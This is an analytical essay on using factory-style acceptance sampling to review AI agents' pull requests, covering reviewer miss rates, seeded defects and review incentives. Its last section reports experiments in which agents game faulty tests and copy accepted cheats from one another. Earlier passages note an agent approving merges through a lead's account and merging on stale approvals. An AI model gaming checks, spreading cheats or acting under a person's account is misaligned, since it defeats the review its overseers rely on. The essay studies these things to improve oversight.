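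The low figure is partly due to the kinds of projects agents work on. In repositories where both agents and people had submitted pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in each group.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found much more human review than Duma and colleagues did, but looked only at merged pull requests. The share of agent-written pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. The closest figure from Duma and colleagues, for repositories with both human and agent authors, is 70%. The two studies used different collections of repositories, and the 70% figure is not limited to merged pull requests, so it can include some that nobody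 had a reason to review.

The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agent-written pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

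Neither study measured how many pull requests were defective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly points out that when companies report how much code passes through human approval, the volume doesn't show how closely people read the code or whether their reading changed any decision.

### The proposal to borrow factory plans

tianpan.co cites the 61% figure in proposing that teams inspect agents' work as manufacturers inspect lots of goods. Each workflow would have its own lots, and each type of output its own AQL, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation. Switching rules would let a workflow earn lighter inspection by meeting fixed criteria, instead of by winning a reviewer's confidence.

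The proposal's sample sizes match the standard tables. Like other popular accounts, it dates MIL-STD-105 to the Second World War instead of 1950. More importantly, it understates how much review a rejected lot requires. In its example, reviewers find three defective pull requests in a sample of 50, and someone then has to review "all 40 remaining PRs", but the lot contains 500, so 450 would remain. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 225 hours instead of 20.

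Three defective pull requests in a sample of 50 are enough to reject the lot at an AQL of 1%, where the acceptance number is one, but not at an AQL of 4%, where it is five.

tianpan.co also suggests what a team could tell its managers: that it inspects at an AQL of 1%, that its samples show a defect rate of 0.4%, and what probability of escape this implies. A single sample of 50 can't show a rate of 0.4%, because one defective item is already 2%. The team would need something like two defective items in ten samples. The 95% upper limit on the defect rate would then be about 1.3%, provided the workflow had not changed over those ten lots. The probability that a bad lot escapes comes from the OC curve and depends on how bad that lot is, so the team can't derive it from the average.

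### A plan for 500 pull requests a week

Suppose 100 of the company's 500 daily deliverables are pull requests, or 500 pull requests per working week. Its staff can review 250 deliverables a week, across all kinds of work.

The company first has to define an item. The natural choice is one pull request at a fixed version, with its description and test results. Agents often build a change as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each depends on the one before. A stack should count as a single item because removing one part can break the rest.

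Reviewers then need a written list of defects that they can check. *DelegateEval* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that carry out commissioned work, has a rule worth copying: a confirmed failure on any necessary condition makes the work unacceptable, however well it scores on everything else. The company's list might look like this:

| Class | Examples | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Deletes or exposes customer data; reveals a password; switches off a security control | Automatic checks on every pull request, and a person reads all those that touch sensitive code |
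| Major | Does not do the task; breaks something that worked; reports a test that no log shows; weakens a test without explanation | Random sample, AQL 1% |
| Minor | Gives no reason for the change; includes unrelated edits; leaves documentation out of date; has no named owner | Same random sample, AQL 4% |

Most of the minor defects are based on what reviewers say they need. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Respondents were more willing to review a change that had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone responsible for it after merging. A correct change can lack all of these, so the company has to decide beforehand whether their absence counts as a defect.

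Each AQL should depend on the consequences of a mistake. *Agentic Code Review* suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A company can set a much looser AQL for a prototype it will discard next week than for its payment system.

Lots should contain one type of task from one model version. In this example, 20 of the week's pull requests touch sensitive code, so people read all of them. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* is a tool that can enforce such a rule. A policy file states how many people must approve a change to each part of the repository. The other 480 form three lots, and the standard tables give these plans:

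| Lot | Pull requests | Sample | Major defectives allowed | Minor defectives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency updates | 350 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Bug fixes | 80 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Configuration changes | 50 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

If a new model version arrives during the week, the company has to split the lots. Dividing the dependency updates into 210 from the old version and 140 from the new one would raise the number of reviews from 50 to 63.

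The lot also has to stop changing before anyone draws the sample. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where agents did most of the coding. After the company began enforcing review by a second person, later edits canceled at least one approval on a quarter of its pull requests. Over a quarter of those cancellations came from edits that only brought a branch up to date with the main code.

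The company can avoid much of this repeated work by inspecting its weekly release instead of each merge. Agents merge their work into a version that only employees use. On Friday the company closes the list of changes, records the exact version of each and rolls dice to choose the sample. Later changes go into the next week's lot. An urgent fix can skip the wait if a person reads it in full.

Reviewers should test each sampled change against something other than the edited lines. Both engineers at Bashi AI said review mattered most when it did this. One of them found a test that had passed the automatic checks but failed three of five runs on the engineer's machine. At that failure rate, a test passes a single run 40% of the time but five in a row only about 1% of the time. *DelegateEval* also recommends running acceptance tests for code in an environment that the system under evaluation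 can't modify.

A person also has to make the decision and record it through an account that no agent can use. Manji found that 71 of 263 merges into the main code had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, so no one could tell from the records whether the lead or the agent had made the decision. A script also recorded four merges as passing their tests when three had failed and the fourth had no test run before the merge. The script had read a summary status instead of the test result for the exact version it was merging.

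If a lot passes, the company corrects the defects that reviewers found, investigates each major defect and releases the rest of the lot. If a lot fails, the company holds it back and looks for the cause. People can then read the remaining pull requests. Alternatively, once someone has fixed the cause, the agents can redo the work and reviewers can inspect it as a new lot. The company keeps a separate switching record for each task type and restarts it at normal inspection when the model changes.

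### What it costs

If a careful review takes half an hour, reading the 20 sensitive pull requests and the 76 in the samples takes 48 hours a week, compared with 250 hours for all 500. The average time is higher than 48 hours because good lots sometimes fail. The table assumes that people read the rest of every rejected lot. It includes only rejections for major defects and leaves out tightened inspection.

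| True rate of major defects | Average reviews per week | Average reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 136 | 68 |
| 2% | 199 | 100 |
| 5% | 363 | 181 |

If 5% of the pull requests are defective, the plan requires more reviews than the company can do for all its work, so the company would have to slow or stop the agents. Tightened inspection would increase the three samples to 80, 20 and 20, raising the weekly minimum from 96 reviews to 140. If someone can find the cause of the defects, having the agents redo a rejected lot takes less review time than reading the rest of it. For the dependency updates, reviewing another sample takes 25 hours, while reading the remaining 300 takes 150.

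Developers may not want to spend even 48 hours a week on reviews. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, which is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the basic plan would take up the review time of 17 developers, and reading everything would take up that of 89. Houck also reports that the median pull request has grown by 64% as teams have adopted AI tools. If review time grew in proportion, the 48 hours would become 79.

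The half-hour figure is an assumption, and real reviewing rates are hard to interpret. At Bashi AI, reviewers gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. At that pace, 96 reviews would take about 15 reviewer-days. But those engineers also wrote code, and one of them had agents read the changes and draft the reviews.

### Where the fit is poor

Pull requests vary in size far more than the parts in a factory lot. A change to one library's version number and a 2,000-line rewrite each count as one item, so the AQL limits the share of defective pull requests, not the share of defective code. Putting large changes in their own lot reduces this problem. Counting pull requests also makes the defect rate easy to manipulate. If one pull request in 100 is defective, splitting each of the other 99 into three lowers the rate from 1% to 0.3% without improving any code. The company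 should set rules for how agents divide their work and watch for a sudden increase in pull requests per task.

Stacks are harder to handle than the definition of an item suggests. At Bashi AI, an agent merged the upper seven pull requests of a stack of eight into the ones below them in 58 seconds. Six of those merges relied on approvals of earlier versions, and the required tests had not yet run on the versions that the agent merged. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, received a new approval and a test run before it entered the main code. The right time to inspect a stack is when the combined change is ready to enter the main code, though a reviewer may look less closely at a large combined change than at each part. Separate pull requests can also conflict even when each is sound. Reading a sample is a poor way to find such conflicts, so the company should run its full set of tests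 on the frozen release.

Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a defect. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers judged work by AI agents. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept a deliverable when the first had accepted it as when the first had not. That is substantial agreement, but the bankers could still disagree about individual deliverables. Differences in strictness can change a sampling plan's result. If one reviewer would call 1% of a lot defective and another would call 4% defective, the plan (50, 1) accepts the lot 91% of the time with the first reviewer and 40% with the second.

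Written criteria can narrow this gap. *DelegateEval* recommends asking separately whether a report covers the client's questions, supports its statements with sources and defines its statistics consistently, instead of asking whether it is good overall. The company could similarly require reviewers to name the item on the defect list that a pull request fails. A second reviewer could settle disputed cases, and reviewers could refer to a set of old pull requests with agreed verdicts, as factory inspectors used standard samples for color and finish. Some judgments about design will remain inconsistent, and these are better recorded as comments than used to accept or reject 350 pull requests.

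Sampling saves little reading when lots are small. The fleet in tianpan.co's opening example produces forty pull requests a week. With an AQL of 1%, reviewers would read a sample of 13 if all forty formed a single lot. If the pull requests came from three workflows, in lots of 13, 13 and 14, each lot would still need a sample of 13, and reviewers would read 39 of the 40. A team with so few pull requests might as well read them all. It could combine several weeks of pull requests into one lot, but they would wait longer for release, and the model would be more likely to change in the meantime.

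The plan has a related weakness for the company's two smaller lots. If 5% of the 80 bug fixes are defective, the sample of 13 misses all four bad ones about half the time. A larger sample would be more likely to include a bad one, but each extra review takes half an hour.

Merged work can be hard to withdraw because other changes soon depend on it. Inspecting the release reduces the harm to customers but doesn't make withdrawal easier. It helps to put new features behind flags, switches that turn a feature on or off without changing the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team behind Anthropic's coding agent does this. Employees use the features first, and engineers can quickly turn one off if it fails. Flags work less well for dependency updates, which the company could keep on a separate branch until the lot passes. Flags don't help with changes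 that permanently alter a database, so people should read those changes before anyone merges them.

### Random samples and risky-looking changes

Many teams choose which pull requests to review by how risky they look. According to tianpan.co, people notice large changes, familiar parts of the code and work that arrives during office hours, while a small configuration change can contain a serious defect. A team that reviews by impression also can't tell its managers how much protection its reviews provide, or how much another reviewer would add. The criticism of human attention is plausible, though tianpan.co gives no defect data to support it.

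Selecting changes by predicted risk can find many more harmful ones than selecting at random. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which code changes will cause incidents in live products. In the paper's example, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, while a random 10% would catch about 10%. At those rates, if ten of the company's 500 pull requests would cause incidents, reading the 50 with the highest risk scores would find six, and reading 50 at random would find one on average.

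However, the score is based on experience with earlier changes, and a new kind of fault may not raise it. Suppose a new model version makes 40 of the 450 low-scoring pull requests defective. People who read only the 50 with the highest scores would see nothing unusual, but a random sample of 50 from the other 450 would include at least one of the 40 over 99% of the time. The best use of limited time is therefore to read the riskiest changes in full and draw a random sample from the rest. This is why the company's plan separates out the 20 sensitive pull requests.

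Large software companies decide which changes people should review mainly by risk. Wang explains that at Anthropic, a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve a change to Claude Code, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. At Meta, a system called RADAR reviews changes automatically and sends the riskier ones to people. Changes from a type of automated task can be merged without human review only after that type has a 60-day record with no incidents, few changes that engineers later undid and few rejections by reviewers. This requirement resembles the switching rules, except that the record depends partly on faults that someone happened to notice after release. Meta also delays each approved change so that a person can still reject it.

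The reported results are good but hard to interpret. According to Adams and colleagues, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts changes because they look safe, so these lower rates don't show that human review would have added nothing. At Anthropic, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. Several other checks were in place, so these figures don't isolate the effect of less human review.

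The software company Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review and that engineers reverted none of them. Vercel calculates a 95% upper limit of 0.6% on the revert rate. The defect rate could be higher, because a defect that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert. If engineers reverted only one defective change in five, a revert rate of 0.6% would correspond to a defect rate of 3%. Having people carefully read a random sample of the 671 would give a more direct estimate of the defect rate.

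In *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a company says its people go back each week over every change that only an AI had approved, "not a sample". Doing this for the 480 ordinary pull requests in the example would take 240 hours a week.

*Measuring Agents in Production* describes two teams that randomly check high-confidence responses, which is closer to acceptance sampling. One team's agents prepare requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. Errors in these requests may be discovered only later, through financial losses or delays for patients, so waiting for complaints would be a poor way to measure quality. To have a sampling plan, the teams would also need to define their lots and set a sample size and an acceptance number.

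## Reviewers who miss defects in plausible work

A support reply that invents a refund policy can read as smoothly as a correct one, so reviewers will pass some defective items and reject some good ones. Every acceptance rate given so far and the tables in MIL-STD-105 and its successors assume that a reviewer who reads a defective item recognizes it.

### How misses and false alarms change a plan

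Let p be the true defect rate, m the miss rate, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good items that a reviewer calls defective. Reviewers flag a share p(1 − m) of all items correctly and a share (1 − p)f by mistake, so

observed defect rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The binomial formula gives the chance of acceptance when this rate replaces p. Suppose 5% of the company's deliverables are defective, and its reviewers miss half of the defective items but raise no false alarms. The observed rate is then 2.5%, and the plan (50, 1) accepts the lot 64% of the time instead of 28%.

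| True defect rate | Accepted, perfect reviewers | Accepted, half of defects missed | Accepted, half missed and 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 97% | 65% |
| 2% | 74% | 91% | 56% |
| 5% | 28% | 64% | 35% |
| 8% | 8% | 40% | 20% |

False alarms make the plan stricter without making it better at separating good lots from bad ones. In the last column, a lot that is 1% defective passes less than twice as often as one that is 5% defective, compared with more than three times as often when reviewers are perfect. In a lot that is 1% defective, about four in five flagged items are good. The company can correct most of these mistakes with little extra work by having a second person check each flagged item. Misses are harder to correct because nobody knows which passed items to recheck.

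Missed defects also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. By the rule of three, if reviewers catch every defect and find none in 50 items, the upper limit on the defect rate is about 6%. If they miss a fraction m of defects, the limit for n items is 3/(n(1 − m)), so missing half raises it to about 12%.

### What people miss in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice mistakes in a coding agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been doing well. Some skipped checks deliberately, while others realized only later that they had skipped them. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". People could also stay busy without evaluating anything, for example by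 repeatedly telling the agent to fix whatever had just failed.

In the main experiment, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent produced two correct solutions, two with a defect that passed the automatic checks, and two with a failure that the checks reported. Participants could submit their work only after it passed the checks, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

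Participants easily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible. Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, they fixed only 28, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. Confidence did little to distinguish good reviews from bad ones. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

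Most participants did more than the required check, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

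Under a sampling plan, a reviewer has to recognize a defect but not fix it, so the relevant miss rate is about 55% instead of 61%. At that rate, the plan (50, 1) would have a 69% chance of accepting a lot that is 5% defective. The 55% miss rate may not apply to professional code review, because the participants were supervising an agent on small tasks, only seven of the 36 rated themselves advanced programmers, and the researchers chose the defects.

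After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but the extra checks they did make exposed the defect more often. Some of this improvement may have come from learning that the tasks contained traps. Even so, a company could give its reviewers similar feedback by showing them defects that they or their colleagues had passed.

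### What reviewers say they would do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners to compare how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI's code less. The most common reason to approve a person's pull request was that tests covered the risky behavior (41%), while the most common reason to approve an AI's was that the reviewer could reason through all the critical cases (55%).

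These answers describe what reviewers think they do. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said of the tests and automatic checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Distrust of AI may not improve detection. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The company should therefore expect a higher miss rate for complex changes than for simple ones.

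The plan also lacks a rule for changes that reviewers cannot fully verify in the time available. In the survey, 44% of reviewers said they would block such a pull request from an AI, compared with 19% for one from a person. Reviewers will raise false alarms if they count every unverified item as defective, and miss defects if they pass them all. The company could give each unverified item a longer review before counting it either way.

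### Why people miss rare defects more often

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

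*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is present, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

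Some of this probably carries over to reading code or documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older attention experiments, in which people watched for brief signals, with medical screening, in which an image stays visible until the expert moves on. A pull request also stays visible, so a reviewer can miss a defect by stopping too soon or by deciding that something odd is acceptable. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

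The percentages don't carry over to reviewing agents' work. A person searching for a gun or a tumor knows roughly what it looks like, while a defect in code may look no different from correct code and show up only when someone runs the right test. But a code reviewer can run tests, and a reviewer of support replies can check them against the customer's account.

Because of this effect, the miss rate is also unlikely to stay constant as agents improve. If 1% of deliverables are defective, a reviewer who reads 50 a day sees one defective item every two days on average. Caruso and colleagues attribute the shift largely to people's expectations about how often targets appear. If reviewers expect defects to be rare after months of good lots, they may be least likely to notice them in the first bad lot.

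### Fatigue and the cost of vigilance

Vigilance means staying attentive during a task in which little goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make this harder by repeatedly asking for approval. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. As agents do more of the work, people also get less practice at it, which leaves them less able to judge the results.

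A visible failure can restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a careful review takes effort that a reviewer values at $20 and catches half of all defects, while a careless one catches none. If a share p of items are defective and the company pays a bonus R for each item that turns out to be correct, being careful raises the expected bonus by 0.5 × p × R. To make the effort worthwhile, R must be at least 20/(0.5p), which is $800 per item if 5% of items are defective and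 $4,000 if 1% are. The company has to pay this bonus on nearly every item, because most are correct before review.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might therefore rationally accept occasional failures or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The company might do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people could concentrate on the tasks the AI does badly.

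*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem affects every payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work. Under the paper's assumptions, the required pay grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The paper proposes inserting known errors into some tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. If 5% of the company's review items contain a known error, a bonus of $800 per catch raises a careful reviewer's expected pay by 0.05 × 0.5 × $800, or $20 per item, which covers the cost of the effort however rare real defects become.

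These results come from a model in which reviewers weigh effort only against pay, but salaried engineers may also care about their colleagues, customers or reputations. Pay may also not overcome the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for finding rare targets improved detection, but that how often the targets appeared had a stronger influence.

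### Measuring misses with seeded defects

The company can also use known errors to measure its reviewers' miss rate. It could add faults to copies of good items, mix the copies into the sample unmarked, and count how many the reviewers catch. It would leave these copies out of the lot's defect count and make sure none were released. A similar system at airports projects images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterward that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take further training.

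Measuring the miss rate precisely takes many seeded defects. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. The company could collect 20 results in four days by including five seeded items among each day's 50 reviews, which would leave time for only 45 real ones.

Seeding can also improve detection, because it makes defects more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary displays without more false alarms. An earlier experiment that added a block of displays with frequent targets also improved detection, but it increased false alarms.

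The benefit was limited to targets that resembled the seeded ones. Students who had to find either a T or an O became no better at finding one letter when the added displays contained only the other. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that the added displays drew attention toward shapes like the more frequently seeded letter but didn't make people examine more of the display. If the company seeded only missing error messages, its reviewers might get better at finding those but not at finding incorrect refunds.

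Seeded defects therefore need to be varied and realistic. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes that people later corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but they include only those that somebody eventually found. The miss rate is also measured on reviewers who regularly encounter seeded defects, so if the company measures it for a month and then stops seeding, its reviewers may start missing more.

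### Second reviewers, deeper reviews and automatic checks

If two reviewers each miss half of all defects independently, together they miss only a quarter. In practice, both tend to miss the same difficult defects. In the six tasks from Dissanayake and colleagues, a single person failed to fix about 60% of the silent defects. Averaging the squared failure rates for these tasks implies that two people working separately would both fail on about 41%. On the hardest task, both would fail 84% of the time.

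Experiments on double review have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which a second searcher did not. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image.

Two independent reviews also give a rough estimate of how many defective items both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defective items, the other finds ten, and eight items are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first reviewer's 12, so the second reviewer's ten are probably about two-thirds of all the defective items, which would make 15 in total. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This estimate is too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

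When reviewing time is fixed, reviewing more items once is a better way to judge a lot than reviewing fewer items twice. If reviewers miss half of all defects, reviewing 50 items once finds as many defects on average as 25 perfect reviews would. Reviewing 25 items twice, independently, takes the same time but finds only as many as about 19 perfect reviews would. Double review is more useful for pull requests that touch sensitive code, where each item has to be right.

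The same comparison applies to reading fewer items more deeply. Spending twice as long on half as many items finds more defects only if it more than doubles the chance of detecting each one. Raising that chance from 20% to 50% is enough, but raising it from 50% to 75% isn't. If a quick reading can never reveal a certain kind of defect, such as an error that appears only when the code runs, the company needs deeper review no matter how many items it samples.

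Automatic checks can take over some of this work. A test that enters a charge and an equal refund would catch the billing defect on every pull request. The company should derive such tests from the requirements, not from the agent's code, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests. Reviewers also need to know what the tests don't cover, so they can spend their time on it. AI reviewers can also read every item, but they raise false alarms.

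### Correcting the plan for a known miss rate

If reviewers miss a share m of defective items and raise few false alarms, the company can restore the plan's protection by dividing the sample size by 1 − m. If they miss half, it would use (100, 1) instead of (50, 1). With these reviewers, the larger plan accepts 91% of lots that are 1% defective and 28% of lots that are 5% defective, the same rates as the original plan with perfect reviewers.

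The company can't review 100 items a day, but it could keep the sample of 50 and accept the lot only if reviewers find no defects. A lot that is 5% defective would again pass 28% of the time, but the company would hold back 22% of lots that are 1% defective, up from 9% under the original plan with perfect reviewers.

To estimate the defect rate of its agents over many lots, the company can rearrange the formula for the observed rate:

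p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

If reviewers flag 4% of items, miss half of the defective ones and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones, the true defect rate is about 4.2%. The observed rate is close to the true one only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

These corrections fail if seeded defects are easier to see than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of seeded defects but only 40% of real ones. The company would divide 50 by 0.8 and inspect 63 items, believing that a lot with 5% defective items had a 28% chance of passing. The actual chance would be 64%, about the same as if reviewers missed half of the real defects and the company made no correction. It would need a sample of 125 to get the protection it expected.

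The company can look for this problem by recording defects that customers or engineers later find in items that reviewers passed. If many are of a kind that reviewers nearly always catch when seeded, the seeded versions are probably too easy. A separate miss rate for each kind of defect would also show where a single average is misleading. If reviewers can't recognize a certain kind of defect at all, m is 1 for that kind and no sample is large enough. An agent that shapes its work to satisfy a check could produce such defects.

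## Agents whose defects spread or depend on being inspected

AI agents often read one another's work, so a shortcut that one agent finds can soon spread to many others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how easily this happens with reward hacking, a form of specification gaming in which an agent cheats to pass an automatic check. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing each design and its predictions in advance.

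### How cheating spreads

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to change the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

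In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file showing each teammate's last submission and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. In a later experiment, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when it contained just one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%.

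In the teams' first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the team file was still empty and they had not seen anyone else cheat. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which promised to accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of the 68 that had an empty team file and no such sentence.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line about an audit reversing an acceptance. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file didn't show whether the tests had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed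 the cheat as accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and the agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows a working method to agents whose correct solutions keep failing. The method is just as useful after a reviewer rejects it, which may be why rejection didn't stop the copying.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbors, with no verdict attached. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Of the agents with at least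 one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above 32%.

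These percentages are too high to apply directly to ordinary work, because no honest solution could pass the tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is a weak basis for choosing a model that resists copying.

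Agents have also copied cheats in working systems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the false ones. It can be hard to tell how much copying contributes to such incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat, and notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

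### What spreading does to a sampling plan

Suppose one in ten of the company's tasks comes with a check that an agent can pass only by cheating, and its agents behave like gpt-5.6-luna. If they work alone, they cheat on 7% of those tasks, so 0.7% of all items are defective and the plan (50, 1) accepts 95% of lots. If they all read a file that contains an accepted cheat, 9.4% of all items are defective and the plan accepts only 4% of lots. Copying therefore makes the cheating much easier to detect, provided that reviewers recognize the cheat.

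The table compares two fleets that both average 2% defective over many lots of 500 items. In the first, cheating breaks out in one lot in 20 and makes 40% of its items defective, while the other lots have no defects. In the second, every lot is 2% defective. The company doesn't release rejected lots.

| | Cheating in one lot in 20 | 2% of every lot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that (50, 1) accepts a lot with defects | Under 0.1% | 74% |
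| Defective items released per 100 lots, every lot inspected | Almost none | About 700 |
| Defective items released per 100 lots, two lots in five inspected | About 600 | About 880 |
| Chance that ten lots in a row would pass inspection | 60% | 5% |

Clustering helps the company when it inspects every lot, but most of this advantage disappears when it skips lots, because three of every five bad lots then go out uninspected. The first fleet is also far more likely to build the record of ten good lots that allows the company to start skipping.

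The record is weak evidence about such a fleet. Ten clean samples contain 500 clean items, and if defects were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the defect rate at 0.6%. If defects come in outbreaks, the limit depends on the number of lots instead. Ten clean lots are compatible, at the 95% level, with outbreaks in up to 26% of lots. For the first fleet, the design effect is about 20, so the 500 reviews estimate its long-run defect rate about as precisely as 25 independent ones.

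Outbreaks can also start small. If one task in ten tempts agents to cheat and cheating grows as it did in Vaid's networks, about 1.1% of items are defective at first and 3% three rounds later. The plan accepts 90% of lots at the lower rate and 56% at the higher one, so a company that waits for a rejected lot may learn of the problem late. Whenever it finds cheating in a sample, it should search the rest of the work by agents that could have seen that cheating.

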